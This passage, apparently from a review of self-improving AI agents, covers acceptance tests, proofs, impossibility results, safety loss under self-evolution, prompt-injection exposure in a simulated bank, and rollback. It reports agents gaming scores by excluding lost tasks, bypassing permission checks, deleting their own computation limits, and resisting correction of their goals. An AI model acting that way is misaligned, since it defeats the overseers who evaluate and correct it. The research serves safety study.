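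TRUST's formal guarantee is weak. With this experiment's settings, it allowed up to 30% of accepted changes, in expectation, to lose 10 points or more. The observed results were far better, but the theorem doesn't explain why. The guarantee also depends on a correction for reused tasks, and Gao and colleagues have no method for determining the exact size of that correction from data.

### Promising candidates with too little evidence

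When an agent stops improving, it may have run out of good ideas, or its test may be too small to confirm them. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, separate these explanations. Their acceptance rule looks at two quantities: L, the contribution to the overall score from tasks that the current agent fails, and D, the average change, up or down, on tasks where it succeeds. If Z is the current failure rate, then

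overall gain ≥ L − (1 − Z)D

The formula counts every change on the successful tasks as a possible loss. If the agent fails 40% of its tasks and D is 0.10, L has to exceed 0.06 to guarantee an improvement. The rule also adds a margin for sampling error.

This caution also limits how high a score can be before the rule stops confirming improvements. If the rule allows D to reach 0.10 and the agent fails 20% of its tasks, the rule can't confirm any further improvement once the average score reaches 0.92, even with perfect measurements. Measuring a candidate's actual losses instead of assuming the worst can confirm improvements above 0.92, though smaller gains still take more evaluations.

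In the experiment, agents with a fixed model modified their scaffolds for data-science programming problems. Three ways of generating changes produced 96 candidates each, in four separate settings. For each setting, Cai and colleagues used 48 tasks to decide which candidates to accept and another 56 "audit" tasks to measure all candidates, including rejected ones. The target was L of at least 0.05 and D of at most 0.50.

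| How the agent generated changes | Met the target on the audit tasks | Passed validation |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 38.5% | 2 of 96 |
| Revision without correct answers | 26.0% | 0 of 96 |
| Revision with feedback on outcomes | 34.4% | 0 of 96 |

One rejected candidate had an estimated L of 0.146 on the validation tasks, almost three times the target, but with only 48 tasks the lower confidence bound was 0.038, which is below the target. Cai and colleagues later reran the candidate on the audit tasks and found good evidence of an overall gain of at least 5.6 points. The agent had produced a useful change, but the validation set was too small to confirm it.

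The rule didn't necessarily reject a third of all candidates by mistake. The audit percentages are estimates, with a 90% interval of 13.5% to 64.6% for independent generation. The target is also loose enough that a candidate could meet it and still make the agent worse. With L = 0.05 and D = 0.50, the formula guarantees an overall gain only if the agent already fails more than 90% of its tasks.

### Which levels the tests cover

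These tests apply to any change that leaves the criterion alone, as long as the old and new versions can be run on the same kind of task. This includes changes to the scaffold, the weights, and the update procedure, though each observation of an update procedure has to be a complete run. Wu and colleagues point out that evidence for one trained model doesn't show that the training method will work as well next time. For answer revision, the tests can assess a general policy such as "always revise once", but assessing a single answer requires a checker rather than a sample.

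These safeguards don't cover changes to the evaluation criterion. PACE's bet is fair only because a useless candidate is no more likely to win a decisive task than to lose it. An agent that can influence the scoring or the choice of tasks can break that assumption without improving. Suppose a useless change wins 60 decisive tasks and loses 60, but the agent marks half of the losses as faulty tests and excludes them. With 60 wins and 30 losses, E reaches about 34, and PACE accepts the change.

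The sample can become unrepresentative even if the agent doesn't tamper with anything. If the agent gets faster at small repairs, developers may start to send it more of them, and bugs collected last year will no longer represent its work. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, notes that most guarantees in learning theory assume data and evaluators that don't depend on the learner. An agent that violates this assumption may still be improving, but these guarantees can't be used to show it.

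Wu and colleagues therefore put the evaluator, the confirmation data, the test code and the record of spent allowances in a protected layer that the agent can't edit. Any change to that layer needs its own justification, because a certificate issued under the old test doesn't authorise a new test.

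## What can be proved about accepting a self-modification

A statistical test limits how often an agent accepts a bad change. A proof could rule out bad changes altogether, but only if its assumptions hold. Some theorems also show that no method can do everything one would want.

### The Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) explains how a Gödel machine finds the proof it needs before it may rewrite itself. The machine runs two routines side by side. One deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other, the proof searcher, generates code for rewriting the machine, together with possible proofs about that code. Both routines belong to the same program, so a rewrite may replace either one.

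The proofs start from axioms that describe the hardware, the program's initial code, the costs and rewards, any prior knowledge about the environment, and the utility function u, typically the total reward expected over the rest of the machine's life. The searcher can add only axioms, valid inferences and direct readings of the machine's own state. The machine runs the rewriting code once it has proved that

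u(rewrite now) > u(keep the current program and go on searching)

The right-hand side already accounts for any better rewrite that the current searcher might find later. If waiting for one were worth more, the inequality would be false, and true axioms could not prove it. Schmidhuber therefore calls each accepted rewrite globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the current searcher. u covers the rest of the machine's life, so the proof also accounts for every later rewrite that this one makes possible. The machine would reject a new improver that looked harmless at first but led to worse edits ten versions later.

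The proof only needs to establish which utility is higher, without calculating either one. If a rewrite doubles the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines and takes a moment to install, it may be easy to prove that switching gives higher utility over a long lifetime.

### Why practical systems use tests

The guarantee holds only if the axioms are consistent, because contradictory axioms can prove anything, and true of the machine's surroundings. For the bug-fixing agent, they would have to cover which bugs people will report and which patches maintainers will accept. Schmidhuber handles uncertainty by adding the axioms of probability, so that a proof can be about expected reward over a set of possible environments. Someone still has to choose that set, and a proof about the wrong set doesn't apply to the real environment.

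Proving that a self-modification is an improvement is harder when the agent uses a language model. Axioms about the hardware determine what the model will compute for any particular input, but nobody has a practical way to derive from them how often adding a line to a prompt will lead to better patches.

Finding the proofs is also extremely slow. The initial searcher tries proof-generating programs and gives each a share of its time that shrinks exponentially with the program's length. If the programming language has 10 instructions, a program of 20 instructions gets about one part in 10²⁰ of the time. The machine could replace this searcher with a faster one, but it would first have to use the slow one to find a proof justifying the change.

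Tests avoid these requirements, and Schmidhuber's own earlier systems relied on tests. The "success-story algorithm" let a learner modify itself freely and periodically undid modifications that had not led to a lasting increase in the rate of reward. The Darwin Gödel Machine also tests its versions on benchmarks. A test can support a useful change that nobody knows how to prove useful, while a Gödel machine has to ignore such a change. Proofs remain practical for narrower claims, such as the claim that a faster file search always returns the same results as the old one.

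### Why no automatic test is always right

An ideal acceptance test would accept every improvement and reject everything else. Moser and colleagues prove that no program can do this for all possible agents if the test must always finish and the agents may run for any length of time.

Their proof uses a very simple criterion. An agent scores 1 if, on one particular input, it eventually stops and outputs 1. Otherwise it scores 0. Suppose that a perfect test V exists and that the current agent scores 0. One can then construct a candidate as follows:

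1. Write a program that contains V and has access to its own code. A classical result, Kleene's recursion theorem, guarantees that such a program exists.
2. Have the program run V to find out whether V would accept it as the replacement for the current agent.
3. If V accepts, the program outputs 0. If V rejects, it outputs 1.

If V accepts this candidate, the candidate scores 0, so V has accepted a change that isn't an improvement. If V rejects it, the candidate scores 1, so V has rejected an improvement. V is wrong either way, so a perfect test can't exist.

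The argument works for any criterion that depends only on an agent's behaviour, as long as some possible agent scores higher than another. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that the result is close to Rice's 1953 theorem that no program can decide nontrivial questions about what arbitrary programs compute. Their proof adds an explicit candidate that is good if rejected and bad if accepted. They also show that no program can always do the easier task of finding one improvement among a generator's proposals when there is one, even if the program can read the generator's code.

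Randomness doesn't help. If a test erred at most a third of the time on every candidate, running it with every possible sequence of coin flips and taking the majority answer would give a perfect test, which the theorem rules out. Hiding the test's code may stop a particular agent from constructing the bad candidate, but the candidate still exists. The theorem doesn't cover tests that consult a person, so it leaves open whether the person would judge correctly.

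A test can easily meet one half of the requirement, either by rejecting everything, so that it never accepts a bad change, or by accepting everything, so that it never misses a good one. The Gödel machine never accepts a bad change if its axioms are true, but under this criterion it misses infinitely many improvements. If it missed only finitely many, a program could list every improvement by listing the rewrites that the axioms prove useful and adding the missed ones. No program can list every improvement, because some depend on the current agent running forever, which no finite run can confirm.

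Schmidhuber answers such objections by arguing that a machine with a limited life faces a limited number of events, so theorems about infinite domains matter little to it. This is reasonable for a machine with a deadline, and Moser and colleagues also use deadlines to restore a guarantee.

### What bounds restore

The guarantee requires limits on how long each candidate may run, how many candidates the test considers and how long the generator may take to produce each one. The test can then run every candidate and return the first that scores higher within the time limit. The self-referential candidate no longer works, because running the whole test inside itself would exceed the time limit. The limits can be large and vary from case to case, as long as the test can calculate them in advance.

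Evaluations of real agents already have such limits, so this impossibility theorem is not what makes their tests fail. But the restored guarantee covers only the score within the limits, and Moser and colleagues show how far that can differ from the true score. In their construction, each update makes one slow, correct answer fast and another one wrong. Applied to an agent with ten bugs to repair, it gives:

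| Accepted updates | Repaired within the time limit | Repaired, but too slowly | Not repaired | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Every update raises the measured score and lowers the true one. This happens without self-reference or any attempt to deceive the test. Occasionally evaluating the agent with a longer time limit would reveal the loss. Moser and colleagues leave open how quickly such losses could grow if the agent adapted to the schedule of longer evaluations.

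For tasks that involve interaction, an exact guarantee also requires a fixed number of steps, a finite set of possible actions and observations, and known probabilities for the environment's responses. A simulator can meet these conditions, but interaction with human users can't, so developers have to estimate the score from samples in that case, which again requires statistical tests.

The theorem is more useful as a warning about agents that can predict their test. An agent can learn to predict it from reviewers' comments or from which of its earlier proposals passed. More samples don't expose a candidate that behaves well only under test conditions. The theorem doesn't establish how often real agents would propose such candidates.

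### Better search and wider reach

Even a correct acceptance test does not show what the successor has gained. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) distinguishes finding acceptable solutions more often from having acceptable solutions to more tasks. An agent's "native reach" is the set of tasks for which some solution would pass verification under its default settings. Its "closure frontier" is the larger set for which some solution would pass with any optional support its rules permit. Neither set depends on how good the agent is at finding solutions.

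Lu demonstrates the difference with small programs that combine eight true/false inputs through seven AND, OR or XOR operations arranged in a tree. The repair agent has to change the operations until the program computes a target function. It either tries candidates blindly or uses counterexamples from the verifier to skip candidates that must be wrong. Both methods try candidates in the same order:

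| Operations the agent may change | Functions it can reach | Average verifier calls, blind | With counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four lowest | 81 | 41.00 | 5.56 |
| All seven | 2,187 | 1,094.00 | 10.42 |

With counterexamples, the search needed far fewer verifier calls, but it could not reach any new functions. Total computation fell by less, because the agent still had to check candidates against the stored counterexamples.

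Permission to edit more operations did let the tree compute more functions. One example is a target that is true if the first four inputs are all true or the last four are. Under the narrower permissions, the top operation is always AND. If the first four inputs are true and the last four are false, the target is true. But AND, OR and XOR all output false when both inputs are false, so the second half of the tree outputs false. The AND at the top then outputs false too, so no search method could find a repair under these permissions.

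Lu's general theorem is that a successor cannot reach beyond the old frontier if its default settings allow only what the old rules permitted and its verifier accepts nothing the old one would reject. Anyone who claims that a successor can reach further must therefore identify a changed permission or a changed verifier. If the bug-fixing agent repairs more bugs after saving notes on past failures, the notes may only have improved its search. But permission to edit build files for the first time could let it repair bugs that were previously out of reach.

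This analysis assumes that the verifier accepts only correct solutions. An ordinary test suite may also accept wrong ones, so the apparent frontier would describe only what can pass the tests.

A verifier also can't resolve an ambiguous goal. For example, a bug report might not specify whether a missing entry should cause an error or return a blank. No single behaviour satisfies both readings, so a verifier that required a fix to satisfy both would have to reject every fix. The agent would have to find out which behaviour the user wants.

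Choosing a successor requires a separate guarantee, because a wider reach doesn't make an agent better on average. Lu's rule compares the old and new versions on m fresh tasks and accepts the new one only if its average gain exceeds

τ + b + √(2 ln(1/δ)/m)

Here τ is the gain developers want, δ is the permitted probability of error, and b is the largest amount by which the evaluation could overstate the gain in actual use. With 200 tasks and δ = 0.05, the square root is about 0.17. If b is 0.10, the measured gain has to exceed 27 percentage points even when τ is zero. Adding tasks shrinks the square root but not b, and developers cannot use data from the same evaluation to determine how large b should be. For real agents, b is probably the hardest term to justify, because it depends on how closely the test tasks resemble the agent's later work.

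### Which utility function judges the change

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) models agents that choose, at every step, both an action and the policy (the rule for choosing actions) or utility function (the goal) that they will use next. The agents differ in how they calculate the value of a choice.

One of their examples is a chess-playing agent that discovers a bug through which it can set its utility function to 1 for every outcome. Suppose that it currently wins 60% of its games and would win only 5% if it no longer gained anything by winning. With these invented numbers, the three types of agent would calculate the following average utility per game:

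| Type of agent | How it calculates future utility | Without the rewrite | With the rewrite | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | With the utility function it will have then | 0.60 | 1.00 | Rewrites |
| Ignorant | With its present utility function, as if its behaviour would not change | 0.60 | 0.60 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | With its present utility function, including the change in behaviour | 0.60 | 0.05 | Refuses |

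Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy keeps acting optimally by its original utility function, whatever rewrites it makes. It can still adopt harmless rewrites, such as faster code. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had reached a similar conclusion for an agent that modifies itself only for a strict increase in value, a condition that the later proof doesn't need. Similarly, the Gödel machine can replace its utility function only if the change is better according to the current one.

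Under the theorem, the agent keeps its utility function whether or not it is a good one. If the designers specified it wrongly, a realistic agent has a reason to prevent them from correcting it. The theorem also doesn't cover tampering with the information that the utility function receives, so the chess agent might still alter the program that reports who won. Finally, the theorem assumes that the agent knows exactly what each rewrite would do and always finds the best action.

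LLM agents don't meet these conditions, and most have no explicit utility function to preserve. The closest equivalent in a self-modifying system is often its acceptance test, and the three types of agent correspond to three ways of designing this test. If each version's own evaluator scores its work, a version whose evaluator approves everything will win, as in the hedonistic case. A test that ignores how a change will affect later edits resembles the ignorant agent. The realistic design uses the old evaluator to score the new version's work, including work from later rounds. This is a sound design rule, but the theorem doesn't guarantee its results, because the old evaluator scores only a sample of the work and can misjudge it. Using the old evaluator also means accepting the evaluative lock, in which the old criterion has to approve its own replacement.

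### Small errors of judgement

The guarantee for realistic agents disappears if their choices are even slightly imperfect. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) consider an agent whose initial plan is worth at most ε less than the best possible plan. Each step yields a utility between 0 and 1, discounted by a factor γ < 1 for each step of delay, so the agent can expect to gain at most 1/(1 − γ) from any point onward.

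A loss of size L that begins at step t reduces the value of the initial plan by only γᵗ⁻¹L. The initial plan can fall short by at most ε, so

L ≤ ε/γᵗ⁻¹

up to the maximum of 1/(1 − γ). This limit grows exponentially with t. If γ = 0.99, the maximum is 100. An agent with ε = 0.1 starts within a thousandth of that maximum, but its expected loss could reach 2 by step 301 and everything by about step 690. With γ = 0.9 and an error that is also a thousandth of the maximum, it could lose everything by about step 67. The agent can agree to a modification that ruins its distant future because, after discounting, the damage looks negligible.

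Tětek and colleagues find that other imperfections don't compound this way. If an agent chooses perfectly but its utility function is off by up to 0.01 per step, its loss with γ = 0.99 is at most 2 out of 100 at any time. It never accepts a modification that looks worse by its slightly mistaken utility function, so its later versions do as well by that function as the first. Small errors in its beliefs about the world or in its discount factor also have a limited effect that self-modification doesn't increase.

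These are worst cases, and the theorem doesn't predict that a typical agent will deteriorate. It assumes that the agent can make any modification at any time and that nobody corrects it. An LLM agent working on bounded tasks may not discount future utility, so one can't calculate when it will fail by putting its error rate into the formula.

The mechanism still matters for real agents, because they make imperfect choices. An acceptance test that measures only the next version's score gives no weight to later damage, much like an agent that discounts the future heavily. The theorem's assumptions also suggest rechecking the agent over time. The loss can grow because the agent has to be nearly optimal only at the start. If it is again within ε of the best possible plan at some later point, its loss from then on is at most ε. No practical test can establish that an LLM agent is nearly optimal,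 but developers can approximate the theorem's comparison of the current and initial policies in the same situation. They can keep a copy of the first version and regularly run both versions on new tasks, including tasks long enough for delayed damage to appear.

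## Whether constraints survive, and whether a change can be undone

A test or proof can establish that a change raises an agent's score. Most agents also work under constraints, such as refusing harmful requests and staying within their permissions. The same change can weaken a constraint, and by the time anyone notices, later versions of the agent may depend on the change.

### Why an acceptance test misses the loss

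Suppose the bug-fixing agent's test set contains only legitimate repairs. An update that makes the agent stop refusing malicious requests then doesn't lower its score. If the same update also helps the agent repair more bugs, it passes the acceptance test, and keeping it is correct by the test's criterion.

Gong and colleagues point out that an evaluator that rewards finished tasks but overlooks permission violations may keep favouring updates that bypass permission checks.

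### Misevolution through the weights

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) define "misevolution" as self-evolution that deviates in unintended ways and leads to undesirable or harmful outcomes. They looked for it separately in weights, memory, tools and workflows.

To study changes to weights, Shao and colleagues compared models before and after self-training. Four of the models were trained with Absolute-Zero, in which a model sets itself coding tasks and learns by solving them. On SALAD-Bench, a set of about 21,000 safety test questions, the share of safe responses fell by 5.7 to 9.4 percentage points in all four. The two models that specialised in code had refused nearly a third of requests for malicious software before the training, but refused only 0.6% and 5.0% afterwards. They report that such losses occur even when the self-generated data contain nothing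 explicitly unsafe.

They also ran the training themselves and tested safety every 10 steps. Safety declined gradually over 200 steps, so comparing neighbouring versions could easily have missed the decline.

The cause of the safety loss is less clear. Pu and colleagues cite evidence that ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken safety, so the loss may come from further training in general rather than from letting the model choose its own tasks.

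SEAgent, which operates a computer and builds its training tasks around its recent failures, carried out unsafe actions in 39.5% of test cases before self-training and 55.3% after. On phishing websites, the rate rose from 18.2% to 71.4%. Shao and colleagues describe this as a loss of risk awareness, but in their phishing example, the original agent avoided the danger only because it failed at the task. Some of the increase may therefore have occurred because the agent became more competent without becoming correspondingly more cautious.

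### Memory, tools and workflows

An agent's safety can also decline even when its weights don't change. SE-Agent, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, distilled strategies from three rounds of work on SWE-bench Verified. With those strategies in its input, it refused 54.4% of requests for malicious software, down from 99.4%.

Shao and colleagues then gave seven models hand-written records of past customer interactions in which some action, such as granting a refund, had earned high ratings. In 71.8% of cases on average, the models took the well-rated action against the interests of the user or the business. They never did so without the records. This test measures how models respond to misleading memories, not how often agents acquire them. In a separate simulation, an agent that built its own memory behaved safely until it received a high rating for an unreasonable refund, and its safety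 collapsed within ten rounds.

The tool experiment used 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless and gave the agent a reason to write a tool. The second was similar but security-sensitive. Across eight models, the second task ended unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. In just over half of these unsafe cases, the saved tool was insecure. In the rest, the tool was sound but the agent used it without necessary checks, so inspecting tools when the agent saves them would miss nearly half of the unsafe cases. The experiment doesn't show how much reuse adds to the risk, since that would require a comparison with agents that write new code for the second task.

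The AFlow system searched for the workflow, or arrangement of model calls, that solved the most HumanEval programming problems. The winning workflow generated three answers and selected one. It refused 5.6% of requests for malicious software, while a single call to the same model refused 36.3%. Shao and colleagues found that the selection step could select a more detailed answer even when it was more harmful.

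If each answer has a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, and the selector picks a refusal only when all three answers are refusals, the workflow refuses with probability 0.363³, or about 4.8%. This estimate assumes that the answers are independent and that all requests are equally likely to prompt a refusal, but it is close to what Shao and colleagues observed. Each model call may have been as safe as before, in which case testing the calls separately would not have revealed the drop in refusals.

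Simple countermeasures helped, though none fully solved the problem:

| What changed | Safety measure | Before evolution | After | With countermeasure | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (Absolute-Zero, 7B base model) | Safe responses on HarmBench | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.8% | A short round of safety training |
| Memory (SE-Agent) | Refusals of malicious coding requests | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% | An instruction to treat memories as references only |
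| Tools (Qwen3-235B) | Refusals to adopt outside code with hidden malicious parts | Not applicable | 7.3% | 69.0% | An instruction to assess safety first |
| Workflow (AFlow) | Refusals of malicious coding requests | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% | A safety instruction for the selection step |

### Greater exposure or greater susceptibility

Attacks on an agent may succeed more often because the agent encounters hostile content more often or because it obeys such content more readily. *Auditing Self-Evolution in Financial Agents* (Li and Zhu, 2026) measured the two causes separately in a simulated bank, where some of the text available to the agent contained an attacker's instructions. The agent ran on Qwen 3.7 Flash and had learned only from harmless tasks.

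Let E mean that the agent reads the hostile text and S that the attack succeeds. No attack succeeded unless the agent had read the text, so

Pr(S) = Pr(E) × Pr(S | E)

These are the results for two of the learning methods:

| | No learning | SkillOpt | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless tasks completed | 74.1% | 83.7% | 85.9% |
| Exposure, Pr(E) | 82.0% | 94.3% | 80.2% |
| Susceptibility, Pr(S \| E) | 60.5% | 56.2% | 59.1% |
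| Attacks that succeeded, Pr(S) | 49.6% | 53.0% | 47.4% |
| Attacked runs with an unauthorised account change | 58.3% | 68.5% | 59.5% |

SkillOpt's learned skills included advice to inspect past transactions and referenced files before acting. This is sensible banking practice, but it also led the agent to read more untrusted text. A test that gave the agent the hostile text directly would have measured only susceptibility, and SkillOpt would have appeared slightly safer than the original.

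The last row also counts harm that the attacker did not specifically intend, such as a payment to the wrong recipient. SkillOpt increased completed tasks, exposure and unauthorised changes in all three independent repetitions of the experiment, but it increased successful attacks in only two. ReasoningBank increased completed tasks by a larger amount without increasing successful attacks, so learning does not inevitably reduce safety. Li and Zhu studied only one model, one simulated bank and a single round of learning, so their results do not establish how large these effects are elsewhere.

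A third method, Agent Workflow Memory, initially looked safest because its agent often failed to act. Its saved workflows contained formatting from another environment, and in 70% of runs the agent wrote out actions as text without calling any tools. After Li and Zhu removed the formatting, the share of tasks completed rose from 31.9% to 75.6%, and the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 19.5% to 57.5%. A safety score is hard to interpret without a capability score, because an agent that does almost nothing will avoid most kinds of harm.

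### What remains after a reversal

Roesner and Kohno (2026) found in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* that faulty feedback can leave security faults in self-modifying coding agents, including Hyperagents, and that successors often inherit these faults even after further evolution on clean tasks. Removing a fault may therefore require undoing the original change, which is harder at some levels of self-modification than at others.

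| Level | Direct reversal | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Answer revision | Discard the answer | Actions the agent has already taken |
| Weight update | Restore an earlier checkpoint | Data, notes and models produced with the newer weights |
| Scaffold change: memory or skill | Delete the entry | Skills and summaries derived from it |
| Scaffold change: code | Restore the earlier code | Altered files, settings and running processes |
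| Change of update procedure | Restore the earlier procedure | Edits that the newer procedure produced |
| Change of evaluation criterion | Restore the earlier criterion | Versions selected under the newer criterion |

Restoring a checkpoint recovers the old weights exactly, but it also discards everything useful the model has learned since. Deleting a memory is more selective but less complete. In the skill-contamination experiment, deleting only the harmful skills recovered much less performance than also deleting their descendants. Finding the descendants takes care. Gong and colleagues note that similar failures in several of them don't prove that they inherited the fault, since they may all use the same flawed base model.

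Suppose the bug-fixing agent adopts a new diagnosis routine at version 10, and its developers discover at version 30 that the routine ignores security failures. Restoring the old routine affects only future edits. The developers can either return to version 9 and lose 20 versions of useful work, or keep version 30 and re-examine every edit since version 10.

A faulty criterion also rejects candidates that the old criterion would have kept. The developers can recover those candidates only if they archived them. Even then, they cannot recover the versions that would have descended from them without rerunning the search.

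*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey that draws on 683 papers, found plenty of work on blocking unsafe information but little on repairing what was derived from it or testing agents after they resume learning. According to the survey, recovery is harder to demonstrate than an attack because one success shows that an attack works, while a claim of recovery has to cover all the relevant places where the influence could become active again. Blocking a harmful action leaves its cause in place if the agent still has the memory that prompted it.

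### Testing the undo before keeping the change

In *EvoUndo*, Sah, Jain and colleagues (2026) propose verifying that a scaffold change can be undone before letting the agent keep it. If an edit raises a time limit from 30 seconds to 60, the new settings contain only the 60. An undo procedure therefore needs a record of the old value and of whether the setting existed before the edit.

Let s be the scaffold's state before the change, m the change, w(s) the record saved beforehand, and r a list of resources that the change opened, such as network connections. The undo procedure u must then satisfy

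u(m(s), w(s), r) ≃ s

where ≃ means that the two states match in everything the system tracks, apart from irrelevant details such as timestamps. EvoUndo tests this from many starting states, because a procedure that always restores 30 seconds would fail wherever the limit had been 20.

In 600 tasks, the model produced 478 useful changes, but 197 of them (41%) failed the recovery test. An acceptance test that measured only usefulness would have kept all 197. The model could not repair any of them when given ordinary feedback and a basic set of undo commands.

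Sah and colleagues identified two causes. In 143 cases, the basic commands appeared insufficient, for example because they could not restore the order of a chain of processing steps. In 48 cases, the commands were sufficient, but the model needed to know exactly what its undo had failed to restore. With that information, it repaired 38 of the 48. With a richer set of commands and only ordinary feedback, it repaired 180 of the 197 failures, which brought the number of useful changes with a working undo procedure to 461 of 478 (96%). The experiment kept the original change fixed, so the model could not pass by weakening it.

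Saving a copy of the affected parts is simpler than EvoUndo, and it worked better where Sah and colleagues could compare the two. When other parts of the scaffold had since changed, saved copies worked in all 300 cases and EvoUndo in 243. When the same parts had changed again, saved copies worked in 159 cases and EvoUndo in 131. Saved copies therefore failed nearly half the time in that situation, which is a good reason to test changes, and reverse them if necessary, before the agent builds on them.

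Neither result covers effects outside the scaffold. If the agent has sent an email or deleted a customer's only copy of a file, restoring its code won't reverse that, and the developers can only try to compensate for the damage.

### Write limits, separate approval and records of descent

One safeguard is to limit what the agent can edit. In STOP, the improver deleted computation limits that the researchers had placed in text it could rewrite. Pu and colleagues warn that an agent that can modify its auditing or rollback procedures may likewise undermine them. However, limiting which parts can change does not limit how those changes affect behaviour. SE-Agent's refusal rate fell by 45 points even though its evolution changed only its stored strategies.

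Separate approval addresses that gap by putting the decision outside the agent and including safety in it. Gong and colleagues recommend making security checks part of candidate selection. A simple rule would accept a change only if

J(new) > J(current) and S(new) ≥ S(first) − ε

where S is the share of safety tests that a version passes and ε is a small allowance for measurement error. It is important to compare S with the first version. If each version only had to come within one point of its predecessor, 20 accepted changes could lower safety by 20 points without ever breaking the rule. The gradual decline in Absolute-Zero is the kind of loss that such a rule would miss.

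The evidence for running safety tests before each update goes live is indirect. Shao and colleagues recommend these tests, but their experiments evaluated instructions and extra training instead. Their before-and-after comparisons did detect large losses in safety, so the same tests could have blocked those updates. The tests would miss any hazard they did not cover, and they would become less reliable if the agent trained on them.

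Records of descent show which earlier memory, edit or version each later one came from. The skill-contamination experiment supports keeping them, since developers can't delete descendants they can't identify. The records also shouldn't rely on the agent's own account. Sah and colleagues tested 300 changes with deliberately incomplete lists of effects. Their system detected every omission by tracking the effects independently, and it raised no false alarms on 300 complete lists. This is strong evidence within the simulated scaffold, but it doesn't cover outside services.

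The saved copies in the EvoUndo experiments are the most direct evidence on rollback. Shao and colleagues also recommend labelling checkpoints that have passed safety tests and rehearsing the return to them. Those tests may not cover a hazard discovered later, so old checkpoints may need to be tested again before one is chosen.

### Whether human approval is enough

These safeguards arguably matter little as long as a person approves every change, as the TaoLive developers did. No update takes effect without permission, and the person may notice a problem that no test covers. The workload can also be manageable. AIDE² made only 99 proposals in eight days, few enough for a person to review them all.

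Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, replies that people can keep giving approval after it has stopped being meaningful. They may no longer understand what is happening but let it continue because the AI argues that it is safe. He compares this to a judge deciding on bail after an opaque system has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges defer to a simple system in a familiar setting, reviewers will find it much harder to overrule a superhuman AI arguing about an even more capable successor.

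This is an analogy about future systems, not a measurement of how reviewers behave. But the misevolution experiments show that approval can fail without any persuasion by the AI, because a harmful change can look harmless. A reviewer reading AFlow's final workflow, for example, would have seen three attempts and a selection step. Reading self-generated training data may not help either, if the data contain nothing explicitly unsafe.

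Human approval is still worth keeping, especially for changes to the evaluation criterion, where someone has to decide what the agent should aim for. But the reviewer needs to see both the proposed edit and how the new version behaves on tests the agent did not choose. For AFlow, the fall in refusals from 36.3% to 5.6% would have been enough reason to reject a workflow whose text looked harmless.
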